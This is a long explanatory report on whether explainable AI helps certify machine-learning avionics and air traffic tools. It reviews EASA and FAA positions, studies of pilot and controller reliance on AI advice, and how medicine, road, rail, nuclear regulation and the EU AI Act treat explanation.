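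Rudin would rule out a black box for a high-stakes decision wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version of the proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Aviation authorities could adopt this requirement fairly easily, since makers already have to justify their choice of model.

Interpretable models often lose little accuracy on tabular data, in which each input has a meaning, such as age or oil temperature. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

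Rich Caruana and colleagues reported a similar result in 2015 for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their interpretable model scored 0.858 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.846. The interpretable model added up a separate curve for each input and a small map for some pairs of inputs, so doctors could inspect every part of it. The researchers could see without a heat map that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive care, so fewer of them had died, and sending such patients home based on the model's predictions could have been fatal.

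In Jia and colleagues' ventilator study, by contrast, the neural network clearly outscored logistic regression and a decision tree. Those are among the simplest interpretable models, so a model like Caruana's might have narrowed the gap. Still, a maker can't assume an interpretable model will be good enough before building one.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images. ProtoPNet, from Rudin's group, identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. In tests on 200 species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built on. However, ordinary network layers still calculate the features it compares. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image compression and small deliberate changes could alter the similarities in ways that make no sense to a person. A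 similar network for landing might match part of an image to a runway threshold without anyone knowing which features produced the match.

An extra 3.5 percentage points of error would also be a serious drawback in a landing aid that was otherwise wrong 1% of the time. Rudin's proposal is much more attractive for systems that read a few dozen sensors, such as one that predicts when an engine part will wear out.

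### When the black box stays closed

EASA has been willing to accept a model that remains partly a black box since at least 2021. According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency expected learning assurance to open the box as far as practicable, through evidence on data, training and verification. The agency called generalisation to unseen operational data the main challenge.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures for the risk that remains. For the landing aid, the maker could add an independent monitor, keep conventional guidance available, or restrict the system to approaches on which the pilot can see the runway. Each of these would limit the harm from a wrongly located runway corner without making the network easier to understand.

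A manufacturer that counts on the pilot as the last line of defence against an AI system's mistakes needs evidence that pilots actually catch them. EASA warns that as AI becomes more dependable, people will come to rely on it without fully understanding its limits, and will then be more likely to make errors when it fails.

For now, a maker can use a monitor to compensate for an opaque network in a system of moderate importance, but has no agreed way to do so in one whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the first release of the joint industry standard will cover only levels C and D, because its drafters had not agreed on guidance for A and B.

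### How far real products have come

Collins Aerospace has developed a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that takes a lot of computation, so engineers already have a method that gives the right answer, as they do for the collision-avoidance networks. The company chose a function at level D, where the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. On this basis, Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, the document in which the FAA settles novel certification questions. The published list includes no explanation of how the network chooses an altitude. The agreement does not certify a product, but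 it is good evidence that an authority will consider a simple network without such an explanation, at least at level D.

Daedalean's more ambitious traffic detection system uses cameras to look for gliders, birds, drones and other hazards that don't broadcast their position, and warns the pilot. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye and the helicopter version Ailumina Vista. AIN (2025) reports that both are intended for level C.

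Daedalean's public statements about its evidence mostly concern data and testing. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Gouverneur said that the company collects images over different regions, verifies the trained network on a separate dataset and then locks it. Gouverneur didn't mention explanations. The pilot probably wouldn't need them, since EASA classifies a better display of nearby aircraft as Level 1A, but EASA's objectives for development explainability would still apply.

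The project has repeatedly missed its target dates. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, its American partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the project at the same time. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected approval date. By summer 2025, the target was the end of the year. That autumn, AOPA reported that the system had passed two of its four audits and that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Meanwhile, the drone manufacturer Destinus had agreed to buy Daedalean and planned to use the technology in its own unmanned aircraft.

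Runway-overrun alerting systems warn the crew when an aircraft is unlikely to stop before the end of the runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected them to be among the first approved uses of AI, followed by traffic detection. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026. But Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that use speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition, and doesn't mention machine learning. Conventional software can do this calculation, so the approval shouldn't count as the first approval of an AI system.

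No certificate for PilotEye or Ailumina Vista had been publicly reported by early December 2026. An approval could have gone unannounced, but that seems unlikely, because Gouverneur had told Scerri that with certification the company would be "practically writing history". In September 2026, EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities that AI was "already being explored" in areas such as assistance to aircrew, but named no certified product. Ryan reported the same month that EASA had not yet responded to comments from the consultation on its first proposed rules, which had closed in March.

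## Do explanations help pilots and air traffic controllers?

Explanations might help pilots and controllers catch a model's mistakes, and researchers have tested them with both groups. But most of these studies measured whether people liked a system, trusted it, felt they understood it, or found it slow or tiring to use. A person can like, trust and understand an assistant and still follow its bad advice. Safety depends most on whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

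These measures can differ, as in this made-up example. An assistant gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 760 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| All advice followed | 78% | 88.5% |
| Advice judged correctly | 79% | 87.5% |

With explanations, people accept more advice and judge more of it correctly, so a study that reported only the last two rows would make the explanations look successful. But people also follow 50% more wrong recommendations. If rejecting good advice wastes a little fuel and following bad advice can bring two aircraft too close together, the explanations have made flying less safe. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit in its title, but to assess any such benefit,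 a certifier would need separate results for right and wrong advice.

Some people who follow an assistant's wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people's decisions on each case with and without AI. It defines over-reliance as following wrong advice when the person would otherwise have decided correctly, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and making a worse decision.

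### Controllers and advice on conflicts

Several projects in SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, have tested explanations on controllers. Most of this work concerns conflicts, in which two aircraft will come closer than the rules allow unless a controller intervenes. The minimum separation is normally 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

In the MAHALO project, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested AI advice on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results for 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Each controller dealt with 18 conflicts. The advice matched the controller's own style, matched the group's style, or came from a model that optimised the solution without regard to anyone's style. The display showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of headings that would cause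 a conflict, or with both the diagram and a written explanation, which included how far apart the model was trying to keep the aircraft.

The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to agree less with the advice when they saw more explanation. This is probably because they could compare the model's intended separation with the one they preferred. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, the median change to the optimised model's separation was 0 nautical miles among controllers whose usual margin was close to the model's, and 2.57 among the others. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers decide whether advice suits the situation, which will sometimes mean accepting less of it.

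This comparison is fragile. Seven measures, four combinations of site and scenario, and three displays gave 84 possible comparisons between the two groups of controllers. Chance alone would make about four of them significant at the usual 5% level, and the paper lists eleven. The researchers also didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so nobody can tell whether the controllers who changed the advice made the outcome safer.

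Matching advice to the controller's style had clearer but inconsistent effects. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with advice in their own style or the group's than with the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimised advice. The personal models were weak because each was based on only six solutions to a conflict, and most controllers didn't solve the same conflict the same way every time.

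*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024), a study for the ARTIMATION project, tested three ways of displaying an algorithm's solutions to conflicts. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. They saw the solution alone, a heat map of the safe and unsafe routes the algorithm had explored, or a storyboard of the solution's steps and alternatives. All 11 experts preferred the solution alone, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. They also rated it easiest to understand, at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, but these differences were not significant. Trust didn't differ significantly between the displays either.

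Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, report a much more favourable result from what appear to be the same 21 people. They report that workload, measured from electrical activity in the brain, was lower with the heat map than with the solution alone, and that the heat map made people more willing to use the tool. But they measured willingness by combining the same two questions on which Hurter and colleagues found that the plain display scored significantly higher. A maker couldn't safely cite either paper's result until someone reconciles them.

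The workload result also calls for caution, because the display accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in the measurements. Lower workload may also mean that a controller has stopped checking the advice. Both papers measure performance mainly through participants' reports, so they can't show whether the heat map led to safer solutions.

The TAPAS project tried more realistic tools with Spanish operational staff. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (2022), by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes one tool for staff who plan traffic flows a day ahead and another for controllers resolving conflicts. The planning tool used a decision tree to imitate a neural network and give reasons for delaying a flight. Planners found the explanations suitable but too detailed for daily work. They trusted an existing algorithm that assigns delays because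 it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them.

The controllers' tool showed the facts of each conflict and a ranked list of solutions, but didn't separately explain the model. Controllers wanted one solution by default and the option to look for others. When they disagreed with a solution, they still tended to accept it if it resolved the conflict. This is reasonable when two solutions are equally safe, but it means a high acceptance rate doesn't show that controllers agree with the system.

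TAPAS also simulated malfunctions while the system was issuing instructions by itself, and controllers noticed every one and took over. Valle and colleagues expected this from well-trained people and warn that controllers who only monitor a system may lose their skills over time. They don't say how many controllers took part or how many malfunctions they faced, and they didn't compare detection with and without explanations.

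Project Bluebird, a British collaboration, comes closer to showing how an explanation can expose bad advice. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment while watching two AI agents manage simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account for its next decision. Controllers saw that an agent called Hawk was treating one aircraft as a problem because it was catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they considered "basically nothing". This let them identify why Hawk was too cautious.

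A more complex agent, Falcon, also displayed its plans for every aircraft, and controllers found this harder to interpret. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and their trust fell as they saw mistakes repeated, which is a healthy response to a poor agent. The controllers were watching at leisure and made no decisions themselves, so it is unclear whether they would have spotted the same problems while managing traffic.

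### Pilots choosing where to divert

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions directly by putting 32 professional pilots from four German airlines in a flight simulator with a tablet that compared airports for a diversion. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too. The software did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what its table showed.

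Eight pilots used each version of the software. When the software gave recommendations, it explained them with yellow and red highlights on the criteria that an airport barely met or failed to meet. Another version showed such highlights as hints throughout the flight but gave no recommendations.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations with highlights | 6 of 8 |
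| Hints throughout the flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints in normal flight, recommendations in an emergency | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two versions was statistically significant. Pilots who saw the recommendations were six times as likely to make this choice, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39 times. Since one pilot in eight made the same choice without AI, at least one of the six who made it with the recommendations would probably have done so anyway.

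The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, because no version gave recommendations without highlights. But the highlights seem to have had an effect of their own. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, which the software marked in red. Pilots thought the wet runway was harmless, and those without highlights mentioned it briefly or not at all. Many of those with highlights found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made Hanover look more attractive. So an explanation can correctly show what the software counted against an airport and still push a pilot towards a worse choice.

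The software was more useful when its advice was good. After a simulated engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with only airport data, and nearly all chose the recommended airport. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots given recommendations with highlights were not significantly faster than those with only the data. The pilots checked the nearest airport first anyway, and those given a recommendation had to verify it.

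The interviews also raise doubts about whether makers usually explain what pilots most want to know. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the software's figures covered, such as whether the fuel estimate included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Makers could answer the most common question by defining the figures clearly on the display and in the manual, without using explainable AI methods.

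### Why people follow wrong advice

Studies in other fields also disagree about whether explanations help. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review of how people and AI work together, reports that explanations can make people accept more advice whether or not it is correct, but also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) calls over-reliance the most common problem in experiments on people deciding with AI. It adds that models can produce plausible explanations for wrong predictions, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the advice is right.

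Whether an explanation helps may depend partly on how much work it takes to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations often fail because people don't think about them carefully. Reviewing earlier work, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) say in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that explanations may work better on difficult or rewarding tasks, where the benefit of studying them outweighs the effort. By this reasoning, an explanation should make it easier to find a mistake than redoing the whole task would. Daedalean's picture of the runway with the detected corners marked does this well, but a list of the weighted factors behind a diversion may take as long to check as the airports themselves.

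Designers can also use "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see the system's advice. The system may withhold its recommendation until the person has made an initial decision, or impose a short wait. This reduces over-reliance, but Mastrianni and colleagues note that it can also make people less likely to accept correct advice. People also find such systems less useful. A maker who reported only that people followed wrong advice less often would be hiding these drawbacks.

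Zhang and colleagues report that showing users the model's confidence has had more consistent success. This depends on accurate confidence figures, and a model can be wrong with high confidence. EASA already asks for an indication of confidence, so makers will have to produce these figures and could test their effect on users at little extra cost.

Mastrianni and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff. Participants had limited time to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They were more likely to be right when a simulated AI summarised the patient's information and then made a recommendation than when they had no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Their accuracy with the summary alone wasn't significantly different from their accuracy with no support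 or with both the summary and a recommendation.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, so they often used it to check their own reasoning. Something similar may have happened in the cockpit, where fewer pilots over-relied on recommendations if they had used the hints beforehand. But the difference was only three pilots versus six, which is too small to justify a design rule.

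### Two minutes to act

Even a good explanation takes time to read. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, and will meet in two minutes. They are 32 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute. If the controller turns one of them by an angle $\theta$ when they are $R$ nautical miles apart, they will pass at a distance of

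$$d = R \sin\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

To keep them 5 nautical miles apart, the controller needs a turn of $\theta = 2\arcsin(5/R)$.

| Time spent before the turn | Distance left between the aircraft | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 32 nautical miles | 18° |
| 30 seconds | 24 nautical miles | 24° |
| 60 seconds | 16 nautical miles | 36° |
| 90 seconds | 8 nautical miles | 77° |

The real situation is worse because the formula assumes that the aircraft turns instantly, and the controller also has to speak to the pilot, who has to reply and start the turn. In ARTIMATION, participants had to keep each display open for at least 30 seconds and could study it for up to 60. In this example, spending the full 60 seconds on an explanation would double the turn needed. If the explanation showed that the advice was wrong, the controller would have to find another solution in the remaining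 time.

Time pressure can also make wrong advice harder to resist. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw a prediction at the start of a task. When the prediction was wrong, people were better at moving away from it if they had more time. This suggests that people may need the most help with wrong advice when they have the least time to read an explanation, though the participants weren't experts and trained controllers may do better.

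Hurter and colleagues recommend that when a controller has to decide very quickly, the system should offer visual aids for understanding the traffic instead of explanations. The TAPAS controllers wanted roughly that, and listed five essentials: which aircraft are in conflict, how soon, how close they will come, the best solution, and when the aircraft can return to its planned route. EASA's objectives on detail and timing allow such a display, with a fuller explanation available afterwards.

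### Learning how the system behaves beforehand

People can instead be taught how a system works before they have to rely on it. Participants in TAPAS wanted explanations during training but rarely looked at them again once they understood the system's approach. José Manuel Cordero, who worked on the project, told the European Commission that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to help, and users then have to trust the underlying logic. The ARTIMATION controllers also considered the detailed displays more useful for training than for live work.

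*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent whose decisions controllers and instructors can replay step by step after an exercise to see how it classified each conflict, which strategy it chose and how it changed the plan. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends training controllers in an agent's strengths and limitations. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that guides pilots through preflight tasks. Two professional Black Hawk helicopter pilots who tried it said that experienced crews wouldn't use it in normal operations but that trainees could benefit.

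This is mostly opinion about what training could do, and the diversion experiment is a reason for caution. Its pilots had received a detailed introduction and knew that the software ignored anything missing from its table, yet six of the eight who saw recommendations with highlights didn't allow for the traffic at Hanover. Telling people about a limitation is evidently not enough. Practice with cases where the limitation leads to bad advice might work better. A maker could test this by training one group that way, only briefing another, and comparing how often each follows wrong advice.

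Two ARTIMATION controllers warned that students who train with AI too early might copy the system's strategies before developing their own. A controller who has learned to resolve conflicts only the system's way would find it hard to notice when the system is wrong.

### A trial that could support certification

Simulator trials are already a familiar way to assess new systems. *HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, includes them in a set of methods for designing air traffic systems with certification in mind, along with usability tests at earlier stages. A trial of an explanation would need representative users, realistic workload and time limits, and some wrong AI advice. It should also compare three conditions: no AI advice, advice alone, and advice with the explanation. Without the advice-alone condition, which the diversion experiment lacked, the maker can't tell whether the explanation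 changed anything.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose people follow 40% of wrong advice when it comes without an explanation, and the maker hopes to reduce this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of wrong recommendations needed in each condition is about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.24 + 0.16}{0.04} \approx 79$$

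Zhang and colleagues had eight decisions per version in the Hanover scenario. A larger trial is hard to arrange because licensed staff are scarce. Unmanned Airspace describes a SESAR trial of AI conflict advice that used eight experienced controllers over three days. A trial with eight controllers in each condition would have to give each controller about ten wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, each controller would have to handle about 100 conflicts. The true number would be higher because decisions by the same person are not independent.

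Making wrong advice more common would shorten the trial but spoil its results, because participants would become more suspicious than they would be in service. To reduce this problem, a maker could spread the wrong advice over several sessions and report whether participants became more cautious during the trial.

The choice of errors matters as much as their number. Some should be visible in the explanation, such as Hawk's concern about an aircraft that was barely catching up. Others should come from factors the system doesn't consider, such as the traffic at Hanover, because an explanation built only from the system's inputs can't reveal these errors and may make the advice look more complete than it is. Participants should range from newly qualified staff to experts, since the ARTIMATION students trusted the advice more than the experts did.

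The maker should set limits before the trial on how much wrong advice people may follow, how much right advice they may reject, and how long they may take. If people follow less wrong advice with the explanation and stay within the other two limits, the maker has evidence that it is fit for live use. If it only makes people feel more confident, it should stay off the live display, though it may still be useful to instructors and investigators.

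## Do medicine, road, rail and nuclear power ask for the same thing?

Doctors, drivers and plant operators also have to judge the output of learned models, but none of their industries has a list of explainability objectives as detailed as EASA's. The table compares aviation under EASA with these industries.

| Industry | Who approves | Main evidence | Explanation of the model | What is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
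| Aviation (EASA) | The aviation authority | Learning assurance, tests and safety analysis | Advised in detail, in guidance that is not binding | No publicly reported certificate for a safety-critical learned system |
| Medicine (United States) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Usually a comparison with a device already on sale | Advised when available | More than 1,600 AI devices |
| Road vehicles | An approval authority in Europe; American makers certify their own vehicles | Hazard analysis, tests and often a safety case | Absent from the main safety standard, advised in newer ones | Driver assistance in ordinary cars, and driverless taxis in some cities |
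| Rail | The railway safety authority, helped by independent assessors | A safety case and a controlled development process | Absent from the main standards | Mostly inspection and maintenance |
| General industry | Often the maker, with an outside assessor | A controlled development process and failure calculations | Absent from the main standard, advised in a newer report | Mostly functions outside the safety system |
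| Nuclear power | The nuclear regulator | A safety case or licence application | Advised | Mostly support tasks, such as searching documents |

### Medicine: approval without explanation

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices fall into the middle class. Their makers usually follow the 510(k) route, by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance in tests. Normally only the highest-risk class needs full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

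Mesko reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that the FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices by September 2026. Of these, 1,230 were in radiology. About 96% were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, and only 21 went through premarket approval.

A maker can complete a 510(k) comparison without explaining its model. If a network flags possible strokes on brain scans, for example, the maker can compare how many strokes it catches and how many false alarms it raises with the figures for an older device, which may be just as opaque. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) noted that a substantial proportion of the AI devices then on the market used black-box models such as deep learning. The FDA's list of AI devices has more than tripled since then.

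In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts define a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and "explainability" as how far a person can understand that logic when someone explains it. They advise makers to provide the logic when it is "available and easily understood", and to describe the device's performance, its known failure modes, and any patient groups that are poorly represented in its data.

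The maker of an opaque device can follow this advice by describing the device's performance and limits without explaining its logic. The principles, which are not binding, include no test of whether an explanation matches how the device works, so a clear but wrong explanation could seem to satisfy them.

Explanation has more legal weight in deciding which software the FDA regulates. Congress excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that suggests a drug dose and shows the guideline and the patient's kidney results might qualify, while an opaque program making the same suggestion would not. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so most of the devices on the FDA's list can't qualify. For other software, providing an explanation can help a maker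 avoid regulation, and the public loses a safeguard if that explanation is unfaithful.

Medical device makers in the United States can also agree with the FDA on certain changes to a model in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes and how it will assess them, and then doesn't need a new submission for each one. If it cites heat maps as evidence, it would still have to regenerate them after each change.

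The FDA has been slower with generative AI. Mesko found no authorised device that used it as of September 2026. In March, the agency had given "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, but that status does not allow the company to sell it. The agency has also asked for public comment on how to assess such devices before and after they reach the market.

### Is explanation a false hope for doctors?

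Many people in medicine think the FDA is right not to insist on explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) give the best-known statement of this view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that, for decisions about an individual patient, current methods are unlikely to earn doctors' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people hope they will. They would rather see thorough validation of the model.

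Suppose a network reports pneumonia and its heat map highlights the lower left lung. The doctor still doesn't know what the network responded to there. It could have been the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, the edge of the heart, or a difference in exposure. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was the cloudy patch. The map therefore looks most convincing when the doctor already agrees with the diagnosis and needs the map least.

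Babic and colleagues also object on practical grounds to making explanation compulsory. A maker that already uses a black box could comply only by adding a post-hoc explanation, and the researchers caution against relying on those. The rule could therefore lead to many devices with unreliable heat maps rather than devices that people can understand.

Tests on chest X-rays support part of the criticism. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods with human experts at marking where a disease appears. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the experts. This shows that a doctor shouldn't use saliency maps to find the disease. It doesn't directly measure fidelity, because a map that misses the diseased area might correctly show that the network was looking somewhere else. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability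 and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), still lists instability, limited fidelity and too little clinical validation among the methods' problems, so five more years of research have not resolved the objection.

*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) raises the further problem that doctors may mistake correlation for causation. If an explanation shows that a low blood pressure reading raised a patient's predicted risk, a doctor might conclude that raising the pressure would lower the risk, when the model has learned only that low pressure and higher risk occur together.

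Supporters of explanation reply that doctors must be able to justify decisions to patients and colleagues. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues make this case for critical care, where clear communication is essential. They argue that explanation can increase confidence, help meet legal requirements and promote fairness and safety, but they accept that there is no agreed way to define or assess it.

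Another reply is that a hospital should judge the doctor and the model together. Suppose a black box is right in 92 of 100 cases, and doctors catch none of its mistakes. An interpretable model is right in only 88, but doctors catch half of its 12 mistakes and never reject its correct advice. The hospital gets 94 right results with the less accurate model. If the doctors also wrongly reject three correct results, the figure drops to 91 and the black box is better. A trial can show which outcome occurs. Studies of pilots, controllers and doctors have had mixed results, which is a reason not to assume the favourable outcome.

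The critics have the better argument about heat maps for individual patients. Their case is weaker against models that are interpretable from the start, and against developers who use explanations to look for faults that validation can miss, such as a shortcut that works in every hospital where they tested the device.

Some ethicists think the amount of explanation required should depend on how the system is used. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a systematic review of the arguments, reports proposals to require more explanation as risk and automation increase. It also reports the argument that an opaque system may be justified where patients have no alternative, such as in a region with very few specialists. The two ideas can conflict, because such a region also has few people who could notice the system's mistakes, which raises the risk.

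### Road vehicles: can the driver avoid the harm?

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, dates from 2011, and its second edition from 2018. Engineers use it to grade each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The grades run from A to D, with D the strictest. For a life-threatening hazard in an everyday situation, the grade depends on the last of these factors:

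| Drivers or others who could avoid the harm | Grade |
|---|---|
| At least 99% | B |
| 90% to 99% | C |
| Fewer than 90% | D |

A person who can step in reduces the rigour required of the technology. ISO 26262 does not require a learned model to be explained, and it mainly addresses conventional faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A neural network that processes camera images can fail to recognise a pedestrian without any such fault. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from these performance limits.

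In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in vehicles. It builds on both standards and covers data, training, testing and monitoring in use. The maker has to produce an argument that the AI system meets its safety requirements, much like a safety case. Explainability is one of several properties that may support the argument, along with robustness and generalisation. A maker can therefore use heat maps to investigate why a network missed a pedestrian and still base its safety claim on test results.

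UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It centres on a safety case that an independent assessor reviews. It doesn't prescribe a technology, explanation method or pass mark. The maker also has to define measurements that would show whether an assumption in the safety case is wrong once the vehicles are on the road.

In December 2021, German regulators approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives the car in slow motorway traffic. Under the United Nations regulation for such systems, a driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take back control. That is enough time to look up and grasp the wheel, but hardly enough to study why the system is handing over. The regulation requires tests, an audit of the maker's safety process and a data recorder, but it does not require an explanation of how a neural network reaches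 its decisions.

### Rail and general industry: standards that predate the problem

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for electronic safety systems in factories, chemical plants and elsewhere. It uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and SIL 1 means fewer than one in 100,000. The European railway standards apply similar levels. EN 50126 covers the overall safety process, and EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software.

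Like DO-178C, these standards don't ask for explanations, because they assume that a reviewer can read the software and check it against its requirements.

Both families mention AI, but people often misunderstand the entry. IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, and EN 50128 does so from SIL 1. The entry concerns programs that try to correct a system's faults while it is running, and it is much older than today's neural networks. It does not ban machine learning, and a maker can depart from a recommendation by justifying the choice. Even so, an assessor who sees the entry is unlikely to encourage the use of machine learning.

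ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission tried to fill the gap with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply the existing safety standards in full, as they might for a small decision tree.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
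- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

The report also distinguishes between AI that makes a safety decision by itself, AI that only supports one, and AI used in a development tool. It discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk. An explanation could help a maker argue for Class II, but so could a runtime monitor or a conventional backup. The report contains no requirements because it is a technical report, but its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

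Practitioners seem to expect a similarly limited role for explanation. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises interviews with 15 experts on explainable AI and certification in Germany. The experts found explanation methods useful for spotting errors such as bias and for talking to one another, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to use. They complained of little guidance on when to use which method, and put more hope in formal verification and in models that are transparent by design. Fifteen people are too few to represent an industry, but their experience matches the limits that experiments have found in attribution methods.

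### Nuclear power: keeping the model away from the reactor

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They suggest ranking each use of AI by the harm a failure could cause and by how much autonomy the system has. A network that shut down a reactor by itself would rank far higher on both than a program that searches maintenance records.

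The three regulators advise makers to start from existing safety engineering and to design the plant assuming the AI will sometimes fail. For example, a network could recommend a more efficient pump setting while a conventional system blocks any setting outside safe limits. The safety case would then rest mainly on the conventional system, which engineers can verify in the usual way. The regulators regard explanation as helpful to operators and assessors, but their paper prescribes no explanation method or minimum fidelity and creates no new requirements. Later in 2024, the American regulator published a review that identified places where its own guidance assumes a person does work that an AI system might take over.

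Actual uses in nuclear power are still modest. In November 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a generative AI tool that helps staff find information in the plant's documents. Engineers can check its answers against the documents, so the tool can be useful without anyone explaining the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies across industries. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the maker of a "high-risk" system must design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable".

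*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. A maker could meet much of this with good instructions, a confidence figure and training. Neither article includes a test of whether an explanation is faithful. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Pavlidis (2024) describes explainability as one of the Act's underlying principles, but notes that the techniques and exact requirements were still to be determined.

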